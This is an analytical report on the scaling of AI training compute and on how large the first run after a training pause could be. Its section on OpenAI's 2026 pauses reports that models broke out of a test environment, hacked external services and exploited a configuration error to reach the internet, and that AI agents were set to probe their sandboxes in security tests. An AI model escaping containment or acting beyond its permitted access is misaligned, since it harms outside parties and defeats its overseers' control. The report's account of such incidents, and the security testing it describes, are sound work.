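Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training time but commits the developer to older technology. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* each year, a run lasting *t* years is worth:

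value ∝ *t* ÷ *g*ᵗ

The value is highest when *t* equals 1 ÷ ln *g*. Sevilla and colleagues concluded in 2022 that runs would last less than 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing speed a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a *g* of 4.05, which puts the best run length at 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

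The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping earlier loses little. With the same inputs, a 100-day run performs 38 percent as many operations as an 8.6-month run on equally fast chips, but has 71 percent of its value after accounting for the later start. A shorter run also lets the developer release a model and learn from it sooner.

Algorithms matter much more than chips in this calculation. If algorithms stopped improving and chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the best length for a run would be more than three years. The model assumes that a developer cannot benefit from progress during a run. This is too strict, since Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips partway through.

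If training times keep growing at the recent rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need more or faster chips to keep increasing the size of their runs. Without longer training times, growth in the size of runs would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold.

### The largest runs so far

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5 × 10²⁶. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its list covers only models that developers have announced and whose training compute outsiders can estimate, so larger runs may well have taken place. Outsiders appear not to have published a training compute estimate for any frontier model released in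 2026.

Extrapolating the growth in training compute gives a second baseline. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. If compute grows at that rate from Grok 4, the largest run in July 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ using the ends of the interval. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a rate of 4.6-fold, which gives 2.3 × 10²⁷.

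| Baseline | FLOP | H100e needed for 100 days at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest published estimate (Grok 4, July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 97,000 |
| Extrapolation to July 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 490,000 |

A developer could have carried out the extrapolated run, since OpenAI could have used 300,000 to 600,000 H100e for an ordinary final training run at the end of 2025.

But developers may not have used their chips this way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4, which reviewers did not find markedly better. It also quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as saying that the large companies put much of their computing into experiments to find better training methods. If xAI's competitors continued to prefer smaller runs, the estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations is too high for mid-2026.

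Longer construction times could also slow the trend. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that every tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to construction time. This applies mainly to a company's whole stock of chips, since the company can still increase its largest run by giving it a bigger share of that stock. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that the existing trends in computing, data, hardware and energy could feasibly continue until 2030. It names tight regulation as one of the most credible reasons they might not.

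### Critical batch size

A developer with twice as many chips can keep the work per chip constant by doubling the batch size. This works well only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens barely improve the gradient.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe this with an approximation from earlier research:

improvement per update = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

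At the critical batch size, each update achieves half of the largest possible improvement. Doubling the batch size doubles the computation per update but raises the improvement to two-thirds of the maximum, a third more than before.

The critical batch size grows with the scale of a run, but researchers disagree about how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that as a model gets better, it takes more text to detect its remaining errors and work out how to reduce them. From this they predict that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek researchers instead reported growth close to the cube root. A third estimate, from Zhang and colleagues, lies between them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their formula as:

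critical batch size = 22.91 × (number of training tokens)^0.47

If the number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute, the critical batch size grows with compute to the power 0.235. For a run with 100 times the compute, the critical batch size is 2.2, 4.6 and 3.0 times as large under the three rules, respectively. The number of training tokens rises tenfold, so the run needs between 2.2 and 4.6 times as many sequential updates.

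The next table applies the formula from Zhang and colleagues to three runs. It assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that the "Chinchilla" study found makes the best use of a given amount of computation.

| Run (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Critical batch (tokens) | Updates | Time per update in a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 57 million | 0.7 million | 12 seconds |
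| 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.8 trillion | 137 trillion | 101 million | 1.4 million | 6.4 seconds |
| 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 29 trillion | 577 trillion | 199 million | 2.9 million | 3.0 seconds |

These are large extrapolations. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* used the formula only up to 152 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what the middle run would need. A later paper, *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), supports the idea that data matters more than model size. It fits a law in which, for each batch size, the number of updates needed to reach a given error depends on the amount of data but barely on the number of parameters.

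Batches can also grow during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size while training models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off. The researchers retrained the smaller model with a batch size that increased according to this pattern, and reached a slightly lower error with 43 percent fewer updates. The leveling off suggests that developers can't count on the batch growing indefinitely, at least at these model sizes.

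### Moving data inside a cluster

Once a larger batch no longer helps, a developer can use more chips only by dividing the model more finely, through tensor or pipeline parallelism. Each chip then does less arithmetic for every number it fetches or sends. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic needs to multiply matrices with at least about 900 rows and columns, or its arithmetic units will have to wait for data from memory.

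Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how large a three-month run could get before this waiting became serious, which they defined as utilization falling below 80 percent of what one GPU can sustain on its own. Their results differ between dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and sparse models, which use only some of them.

| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
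|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, every chip linked at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. In an ordinary H100 system, it joins only the eight chips in one server.

A 100-day run at 30 percent utilization would need 3.9 million H100e to reach the H100 threshold for dense models and 14 million to reach the threshold for sparse models. Colossus 2 had 1.48 million H100e in November 2026, well below both figures. A joint run by the five largest American developers would exceed the threshold for dense models but not the one for sparse models.

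Adding chips beyond the threshold still allows a larger run. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the chips would then make the run 1.6 to 1.7 times as large.

The thresholds date from 2024, and nobody appears to have recalculated them for Blackwell or Rubin. A simplified formula in the paper makes a rough update possible. For dense models whose weights stay in the chips' main memory, it reduces to:

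threshold ∝ (duration × batch size ÷ layers)² × (network bandwidth² × memory bandwidth ÷ arithmetic speed²)²

The A100 has a higher threshold than the faster H100 because an H100 server has 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of an A100 server but only about twice the network and memory bandwidth. This difference lowers the H100's threshold by about a quarter.

Blackwell racks improve the balance because NVLink joins 72 GPUs in each rack instead of eight. Compared with an eight-GPU H100 server, one rack has about 23 times the arithmetic speed and 21 times the memory bandwidth. If each GPU keeps the H100's 400 Gbps connection to the rest of the cluster, the rack has 9 times the network bandwidth. The formula then gives a threshold about 11 times as high, or roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching it in 100 days would take about 45 million H100e, more than the total sold by September 2026. This estimate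 could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because the formula squares its inputs, which magnifies small errors. But it suggests the original H100 threshold is too low for a cluster built from Blackwell racks.

A longer run or larger batches could raise the threshold further. Extending a run from three months to nine would multiply the threshold by nine, since each update could take longer. Batch size matters just as much. The simplified formula uses batches of 4 million tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 used up to 63 million. Batches 15 times as large would raise the threshold by a factor of 225, although part of this gain would disappear for a sparse model. In the full simulation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the faster batch growth DeepSeek reported would raise the H100 threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, but they consider that result rather optimistic.

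### The latency wall

Latency would limit training speed even if bandwidth were unlimited. Each update requires computing the model's layers in order, forward and then backward, and each step takes a minimum time. An A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds to start and finish a matrix multiplication, however small, and combining results across eight GPUs takes about 9 more. Epoch AI estimates that a layer therefore takes at least 110 microseconds per update within one server, and about 400 microseconds when many servers share the layer.

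Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that these delays limit a three-month run on H100s to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. In a related calculation that allows up to nine months, Epoch AI puts the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Near this limit, adding chips no longer makes a run faster.

The existing stock of chips is far too small for a run to reach the wall. At 30 percent utilization, a run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in 100 days would need almost 4 billion H100e, over 90 times as many as chip designers had sold by September 2026. Under the scaling rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the 10²⁹ FLOP run in the earlier table would train a model with about 380 layers. At 400 microseconds per layer, each update would take at least 0.15 seconds, well below the 3.0 seconds per update that would still let the run finish on time.

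### Hardware failures

Large clusters fail often because they contain so many parts. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 failures, about one every three hours, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, the 440,000 GPUs in Colossus 2 would have a failure every 7 minutes. Google simulated 1.2 million chips using a rate nearly six times as high, at which Colossus 2 would have a failure every 72 seconds.

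Developers limit the damage by saving the state of the model at regular intervals, which they call checkpointing. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* expresses the trade-off as:

share of time lost = (time to save ÷ interval) + (failures per second × interval ÷ 2)

Both times are in seconds. The second term accounts for failures, each of which destroys half an interval's work on average. For Llama 3.1, saving took about 2.5 seconds, the best interval was about 4 minutes, and the run lost 2.1 percent of its time.

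With 440,000 GPUs and the same saving time, the best interval would be 45 seconds, and the loss would rise to 11 percent. Developers can reduce the loss by copying the state into the memory of other GPUs instead of writing it to storage. Epoch AI estimates that this would take 0.32 seconds for a model like Llama 3.1, which would cut the loss at Colossus 2 to 4 percent.

These figures leave out the time needed to restart. Epoch AI estimates that loading the saved state from storage took Meta about 5 minutes per failure. That delay is tolerable when failures come every three hours, but not when they come every 7 minutes. A very large run therefore needs copies of its saved state in memory and spare servers that are already switched on. A cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers would need only about 480 spares if each repair took a day.

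The method stops working when saving progress takes as long as the average time between failures. With Llama 3.1's settings, Epoch AI estimates that this happens at 70 million GPUs if progress is saved to storage, and at 560 million if copies are kept in memory. The limit is higher if larger clusters train larger models. These calculations exclude power cuts, fires and software errors, which can stop every chip at once. In 2024 only Google had described using the memory-based method for a frontier model.

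Records from completed runs suggest that the losses are manageable. Lockwood, who compiles data on supercomputer reliability, lists training as running 90 percent of the time for Llama 3 and 85 to 97 percent for Google's Gemini. A run that achieved 33 percent utilization while active, and was active 90 percent of the time, would average about 30 percent utilization overall.

### Training data

A larger run also needs more data. Under the Chinchilla ratio, the 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP run would need 137 trillion tokens, and the 10²⁹ FLOP run 577 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed by 2024 contained about 15 trillion. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates. The supply could be as low as 100 trillion if only existing collections are counted, or as high as 3,000 trillion if private text is included. Using all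 500 trillion tokens from the indexed web once would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Much of that text is poor. FineWeb, a public dataset, excludes about 85 percent of the text collected for it. If developers excluded the same share of the whole indexed web, 75 trillion tokens would remain. The smaller run would have to go through them about twice and the larger one almost eight times, and each repetition would teach the model less.

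Images, video and audio could provide more training data. Epoch AI estimates that the internet's images and video are equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens and its audio to another 50 to 100 trillion. Allowing for growth, data quality and repeated use, it expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. It is still uncertain whether training on video improves a model's writing or programming as much as training on more text would.

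The Chinchilla ratio comes from dense models, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that the best ratio for sparse models is not well established. A developer short of text could also train a larger model on fewer tokens, though this would use compute somewhat less efficiently.

Models can generate training data, but this uses chips that could otherwise do the training. Epoch AI considers a case in which an existing model writes the whole dataset for a successor trained with ten times as much computation. Writing the data would take about as much computation as training on it. If a developer with 20 million H100e had to split them evenly between writing data and training, the training run would shrink from 1.0 × 10²⁹ to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Reinforcement learning depends less on the supply of web pages because the model writes most of the text itself, but developers need enough tasks whose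 answers they can check.

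## How much larger the first run after a pause could be

Suppose all frontier training stopped for a year from the end of September 2026 while factories kept shipping chips. The first run afterwards could use about 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the largest site Epoch AI expects by October 2027. That is four times the 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the training compute trend gives for July 2026. Without the pause, runs would have grown fivefold in a year at the trend rate. A developer could exceed that only by joining several sites or taking chips from other work, which Google could have done in September 2026 without any pause. If companies also stopped installing chips, any jump would come only from capacity they already had.

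### The overhang argument

A compute overhang is computing capacity that exists but that no training run has yet used. Some opponents of a pause fear that it would create a large overhang, because chips would accumulate while training was paused. Jeffrey Heninger explains this worry in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written for AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop. If progress is steady, safety researchers and society have time to get used to each level of capability, but after a pause, several years' worth of progress might arrive almost at once.

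Such a jump would require four things:

1. Chips keep accumulating during the pause.
2. Developers can combine them in one run.
3. At least one developer does so as soon as the pause ends.
4. No limit on the size of a run, legal or technical, outlasts the pause.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, separates the claim that a pause would do net harm from the weaker claim that it would help less than it first appears. People draw both conclusions from the overhang argument, and the size of the first run after a pause helps decide between them. If that run is smaller than the one developers would have reached by then without a pause, the pause has still delayed runs of that size, although the increase when the pause ends is unusually large. If it is larger, developers have reached that size sooner than they otherwise would have.

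"Overhang" can also mean the gap between the number of chips needed to train a model and the number needed to run it, which exists whether or not anyone pauses training. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang*, another AI Impacts essay, guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but could run it on eight. On those numbers, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies of the model.

Some critics reject the overhang argument regardless of the size of the jump. The If Anyone Builds It piece *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls it "a pretty bad argument", partly because intelligence probably has thresholds. Humans evolved gradually from apelike ancestors, but the effects of human intelligence were not gradual. If the same holds for AI, smooth growth in computing would not guarantee gradual effects.

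### Would chips keep accumulating?

According to one reply to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, if Nvidia released three new generations during a three-year pause, each four times as fast as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing afterwards. The fourfold figure comes from comparing two gaming cards. Epoch AI estimates that computing speed per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, which gives only a 2.5-fold gain over three years. The stock of chips can grow much faster than that, but only if buyers keep spending more.

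Heninger argues that restricting AI should slow progress in both GPUs and TPUs, because AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* took the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence against a sudden jump. Manufacturers that expand cautiously in a boom might expand even less after losing part of their demand. That caution persisted. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* said that nobody was scaling up.

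The commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage, and the evidence from 2026 supports that conclusion for a pause that covers only training. According to CNAS (2026), AI companies short of computing power had to choose among stricter limits for customers, higher prices, less research, smaller models and a worse product. Customers could therefore use many of the chips freed by a pause in training, which would keep sales up. But those chips would be earning money when the pause ended, and developers would have to take them from customers to use them in a training run.

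### Could developers use the chips at once?

Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, compares two simple models of what happens when a developer resumes. In one, the developer catches up at once with the size of run it would have reached without stopping. In the other, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause costs it a full year. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between them. A single formula can cover both models and everything in between:

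first run after the pause = last run before it × 5^(*c* × years of pause)

Training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, and *c* measures how fully the first run after a pause catches up with that growth, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. After a one-year pause, a *c* of 0.5 would make the first run 5^0.5, or about 2.2, times as large as the last run before the pause.

Stein-Perlman gives several reasons why *c* should be below 1. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, because large runs reveal problems that small ones do not. Progress in AI also speeds up further progress, because better models help researchers, bring in revenue, attract investors and make it easier to hire. A pause would weaken these effects.

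Stein-Perlman asked whether any laboratory could quickly do a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP without wasting most of the computing. That run would take 100 days on about 2 million H100e, and Google could have committed 3.3 million in September 2026. The number of chips no longer rules out such a run, but nobody has publicly shown that they can train a model efficiently at that scale.

Heninger adds that new technologies depend on hype. A ban would signal to investors that AI was not the next big thing, and some researchers would change careers. Money might return quickly, but researchers would take longer to come back. This objection is strongest for a ban that lasts several years and also covers products. During a short pause in training, developers could keep selling the models they already had.

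### Would the limits end with the pause?

The overhang argument depends on a restriction ending completely on a known date. Heninger thinks this is rare. The coalition that wins a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence. Governments also tend to replace bans with permanent rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules remain stricter than they were before the halt.

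A limit on training could still end suddenly. Stein-Perlman's examples include a law expiring, a court striking it down, and a government repealing it after a rival country makes a frightening advance. Developers might also evade the limit and use the accumulated chips before the pause officially ends.

He suggests that governments could raise a ceiling on training compute gradually instead of removing it. If the ceiling started at the size of the last run and rose by 50 percent each quarter, it would be five times as high after a year. Runs could then grow at the old rate without a sudden jump.

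### Precedents in other technologies

Heninger looked for earlier cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its inputs kept improving. He used 135 data sets on costs and production from the Performance Curve Database and 21 case studies that AI Impacts had assembled to study sudden progress. He checked several hundred graphs for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend.

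The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. One new record followed in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car set the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but stalled again before quite reaching the prewar trend. Few people spent much money on these cars, so a more important technology might have behaved differently.

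Other candidates fit less well. Optical fiber capacity stalled and then caught up with its trend, but the cause was technical. The next generation needed three improvements at once, while most earlier ones had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists invented new designs. After the United States ended Prohibition in 1933, Americans drank less than they had before it began, which does not suggest a sudden, large drop in the price of alcohol. The US Navy between the world wars came up as a partial match in a LessWrong discussion of the study, but the navies of the other great powers did not follow the same pattern.

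Heninger considers an overhang plausible but concludes that developers would more likely resume at their old rate or a slower one, if the ban ended at all. His search supports his point about bans better than his point about growth, because he does not say how many of the data sets contain a pause imposed from outside. Without that number, one match in several hundred graphs cannot show how often such a pause leads to a jump.

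There is also good reason to expect more catch-up in AI than in Heninger's cases, provided that chip sales continue. A reader of the study replied on AI Impacts that research on the technology itself limits progress in many fields, whereas AI may be limited by computing, which will keep getting cheaper.

### Slack, growth and the no-pause trend

Three quantities determine whether the first run after a pause exceeds the trend. Slack is the capacity a developer could have committed on the day the pause began, divided by the capacity the last run used. Growth is the factor by which the developer's capacity rises during the pause. Multiplying them gives the post-pause jump, the ratio of the first run afterwards to the last one before:

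post-pause jump = slack × growth during the pause

Without a pause, training runs growing at the recent rate would have become five times as large after one year and 125 times as large after three.

The table gives the slack in September 2026 relative to the two baselines, the extrapolated run and Grok 4. To finish in 100 days at 30 percent utilization, the extrapolated run would need 490,000 H100e and Grok 4 would need 97,000.

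| Capacity committed to one run | H100e | Slack, extrapolated run | Slack, Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, all users | 1.1 million | 2.3 | 11 |
| OpenAI, other research stopped | 1.8 million | 3.7 | 18 |
| Google, half of its own use | 3.3 million | 6.8 | 34 |
| Five largest American developers | 6.4 million | 13 | 66 |

The choice of baseline changes every result by a factor of five. If Grok 4 was still the largest run when the pause began, even a run at Colossus 2 would have been 11 times as large with no growth. But developers would then have left most of their usable capacity out of their largest runs for more than a year, so something other than the number of chips, such as cost or a preference for experiments, must have limited those runs. More chips alone would not remove that limit, so this baseline, which allows the largest jump, also gives the most reason to doubt that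 a developer would make it.

### Three rules for chips

The stock's growth during a pause depends on chip sales and installation. All three rules start from the September 2026 estimates of 42 million H100e sold, including 9 million in the last quarter, and 33 million running if installation takes one quarter.

If sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, designers would sell another 43 million by the end of June 2027. All of these and the earlier 42 million could be running by September. If sales instead fell by half at the start of the pause and stayed there, designers would sell 4.5 million a quarter, or about 13 million by the end of June. If companies stopped installing chips, the running stock would stay at 33 million or shrink slightly as chips failed.

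| Rule during the pause | Running after 1 year (H100e) | Growth | Running after 3 years (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales continue to grow | 85 million | 2.59 | 541 million | 16.5 |
| Sales fall by half | 55 million | 1.68 | 91 million | 2.78 |
| Installation stops | 33 million | 1.00 | 33 million | 1.00 |

Even if sales halved, the running stock would grow by two-thirds in the first year, partly because companies would still be installing the 9 million H100e they had just bought. If installation took two quarters, the backlog would be larger and the running stock would nearly double.

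A ban on installation would have less effect if factories kept producing. After a year of rising sales, about 74 million H100e would be in storage. At the efficiency of GB200 systems, these chips would need 61 gigawatts for servers and network equipment, about 65 times the IT power of Colossus 2 in September 2026. Owners could not switch on most of them quickly unless they had also been allowed to build data centers and power supplies.

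Applying these growth rates to the extrapolated baseline gives the jumps below. The first row assumes that the next run uses the same share of the world's chips as the last. The other rows assume that each developer's capacity grows as fast as the world stock.

| Capacity used for the first run | Installation stops | 1 year, sales continue | 1 year, sales halve | 3 years, sales continue | 3 years, sales halve |
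|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of the stock | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 17 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, other research stopped | 3.7 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 61 | 10 |
| Google, half of its own use | 6.8 | 18 | 11 | 110 | 19 |
| Five largest American developers | 13 | 34 | 22 | 215 | 36 |
| For comparison: no pause | | 5.0 | 5.0 | 125 | 125 |

If Grok 4 were the last run before the pause, the jumps in the developers' rows would be five times as large, and those in the first row would stay the same.

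### After a one-year pause

If a developer used the same share of the world's chips for its first run after the pause as it did before, the run would fall below the trend under all three rules. If chip sales continued during the pause, the run would be 2.6 times as large as the last one, about halfway between no growth and the fivefold growth expected without a pause. Training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips because developers have also been training for longer and using a larger share of the available chips.

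Training runs at a single site could grow somewhat more. The largest site's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year in Epoch AI's record, so if the last run before the pause and the first one afterwards each filled the largest site, the second would be 3.3 times as large. That is more than the 2.2-fold difference between runs half a year apart at the trend rate, but less than the fivefold growth expected without a pause. If the developer also extended the run by 40 percent, the yearly increase in the recent trend, the jump would be 4.6-fold, still slightly below fivefold.

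However, the extrapolated run would have used less than half of Colossus 2. If the first run to use all of the largest site came after the pause, and the site had grown 3.3-fold, that run would be 7.5 times as large as the last one before the pause. It would require about 3.6 million H100e at one site in the autumn of 2027, but Epoch AI's latest projections show a maximum of 2.0 million. A run on 2.0 million H100e would be 4.1 times as large as the last one before the pause.

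To exceed the no-pause trend, the first run after a pause would need more than 2.4 million H100e for 100 days, so a developer would have to connect at least two of the sites now planned. OpenAI could reach 4.7 million H100e if its capacity grew with the world stock and it stopped its other research. Google could reach 8.5 million by stopping its other research and diverting chips from its products. Both would exceed the trend even if chip sales fell by half. If no more chips were installed, Google would still exceed it but OpenAI would not.

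Google's slack of 6.8 is larger than a year of growth at the trend rate, so it could have made that jump in September 2026. The pause matters for Google only because it makes the possible run larger or gives the company a stronger reason to pay for one. A company that had gone a year without a new model, and expected its competitors to start large runs on the same day, might accept more disruption to its products than it does now, though no precedent shows how much more.

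The comparison slightly favours the post-pause run because that run takes 100 days to complete, and the no-pause trend would have risen by another 55 percent in that time. By the day the run finishes, the trend's fivefold growth would have become almost eightfold, slightly more than the 7.5-fold jump at a single site growing at the trend rate.

### After a three-year pause

If sales continued to grow during a three-year pause, the five developers together could then do a run 215 times as large as the last one, compared with the 125-fold growth expected without a pause. OpenAI and Google would each fall short of 125-fold growth on their own. If sales fell by half, the five together could do a run only 36 times as large as the last one. If installation stopped, they could do a run no larger than they could have done at the start of the pause, and a smaller one if any chips had broken down.

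At the illustrative failure rate of 5 percent a year, a three-year stop would remove about 14 percent of the chips. Retirement could remove more, although Tom's Hardware reports that analysts disagree about how soon older accelerators become useless. Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and that building a very large data center usually takes several. If companies had cancelled such projects early in the pause, the stock could not return to its old growth rate as soon as training resumed.

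Three years of uninterrupted sales growth is an extreme assumption. A stock of 541 million H100e would need about 450 gigawatts of IT power at the efficiency of GB200 systems. Newer chips would need less, but power or money could well become a limit before the stock got that large. A single site growing 3.3-fold a year would reach 40 million H100e in three years, about ten times the largest site Epoch AI projects for January 2028.

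The 125-fold growth without a pause is just as doubtful. A run of that size would take 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 61 million H100e for 100 days. That is 11 percent of the running stock in the highest scenario, compared with 1.5 percent for the extrapolated run in 2026. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20 percent of the world's computing and quadruple their capacity every year while the world stock triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and their growth would then depend on total chip production. To sustain fourfold growth, worldwide investment would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

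If developers stopped lengthening their runs, no-pause growth would fall to 3.6-fold a year, or 47-fold over three years. OpenAI and Google could then both exceed 47-fold growth after a three-year pause if chip sales kept rising. If runs grew only as fast as the chip stock, no-pause growth would be about 17-fold over three years, and the five developers' 13-fold slack would nearly match that even without new chips.

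Technical limits could also reduce the largest jumps. The five developers' combined run would use about 5.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than twice the rough data-movement threshold for Blackwell racks. A run of 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 1,000 trillion training tokens under the Chinchilla ratio, twice the estimated text on the indexed web. Developers would face the same limits without a pause, but would have had three years of progressively larger runs to find ways around them.

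### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training twice in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

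On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point. *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for OpenAI's next model, reports that the company restarted that run on August 28 but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

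Some of the chips probably stayed in use during the pause, since smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. The Deep View reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME the company had moved a significant amount of computing and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI has not said how many chips it moved or how many it left unused.

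OpenAI's second pause began in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, and the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used some computing for security tests during the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws.

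Neither pause was long enough to add much hardware. The growth over a short period is:

growth = yearly growth factor^(days ÷ 365)

At the largest site's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, capacity would increase by about 4.7 percent in two weeks. OpenAI's capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, which is 5.5 percent in two weeks and 4.3 percent in 11 days. The largest run was on hold for longer, but if the hold was a response to the July incident, it lasted at most about eight weeks. OpenAI's capacity would have grown by no more than 25 percent in that time. In its announcements, OpenAI does not mention making the run larger when it restarted.

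The new safeguards may have taken more capacity from the next run than two weeks of growth added. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference it monitors, though the share varies widely between workloads. If generating attempts takes 80 percent of a reinforcement learning run's computing, as it did for INTELLECT-2, monitoring every attempt would add 16 percent to the total. On the same number of chips, the run would have to be about 14 percent smaller.

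## What a larger run would add to capability

Ten times as much training compute, with no other change, would probably add about as much capability as frontier models have recently gained every eight to ten months. After a one-year pause, the largest site in Epoch AI's projections could support a run about four times as large as the last one, equivalent to about five months of recent gains. Algorithmic progress during the pause could matter just as much, since it accounts for roughly half of those gains.

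### Compute and prediction error

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text it has not seen. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the training run. The best known comes from the Chinchilla study:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

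*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors from limited model size and limited data. The study's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

If a developer moves from a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to one of 5 × 10²⁷, the model and the dataset each become 3.2 times as large under the Chinchilla ratio. The model term shrinks by 32 percent and the data term by 28 percent, but the loss falls only from 1.78 to 1.75, because most of the loss is the fixed term *E*. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 16.9 to 17.3 percent. Both runs are far larger than any in the study, so these numbers are only illustrative.

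A small drop in loss can still make a large difference to what a model can do. A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 99 percent of the time completes the whole task 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it completes the task 61 percent of the time. The loss is also an average over every kind of text, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at programming or at predicting punctuation.

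Researchers therefore measure skill with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

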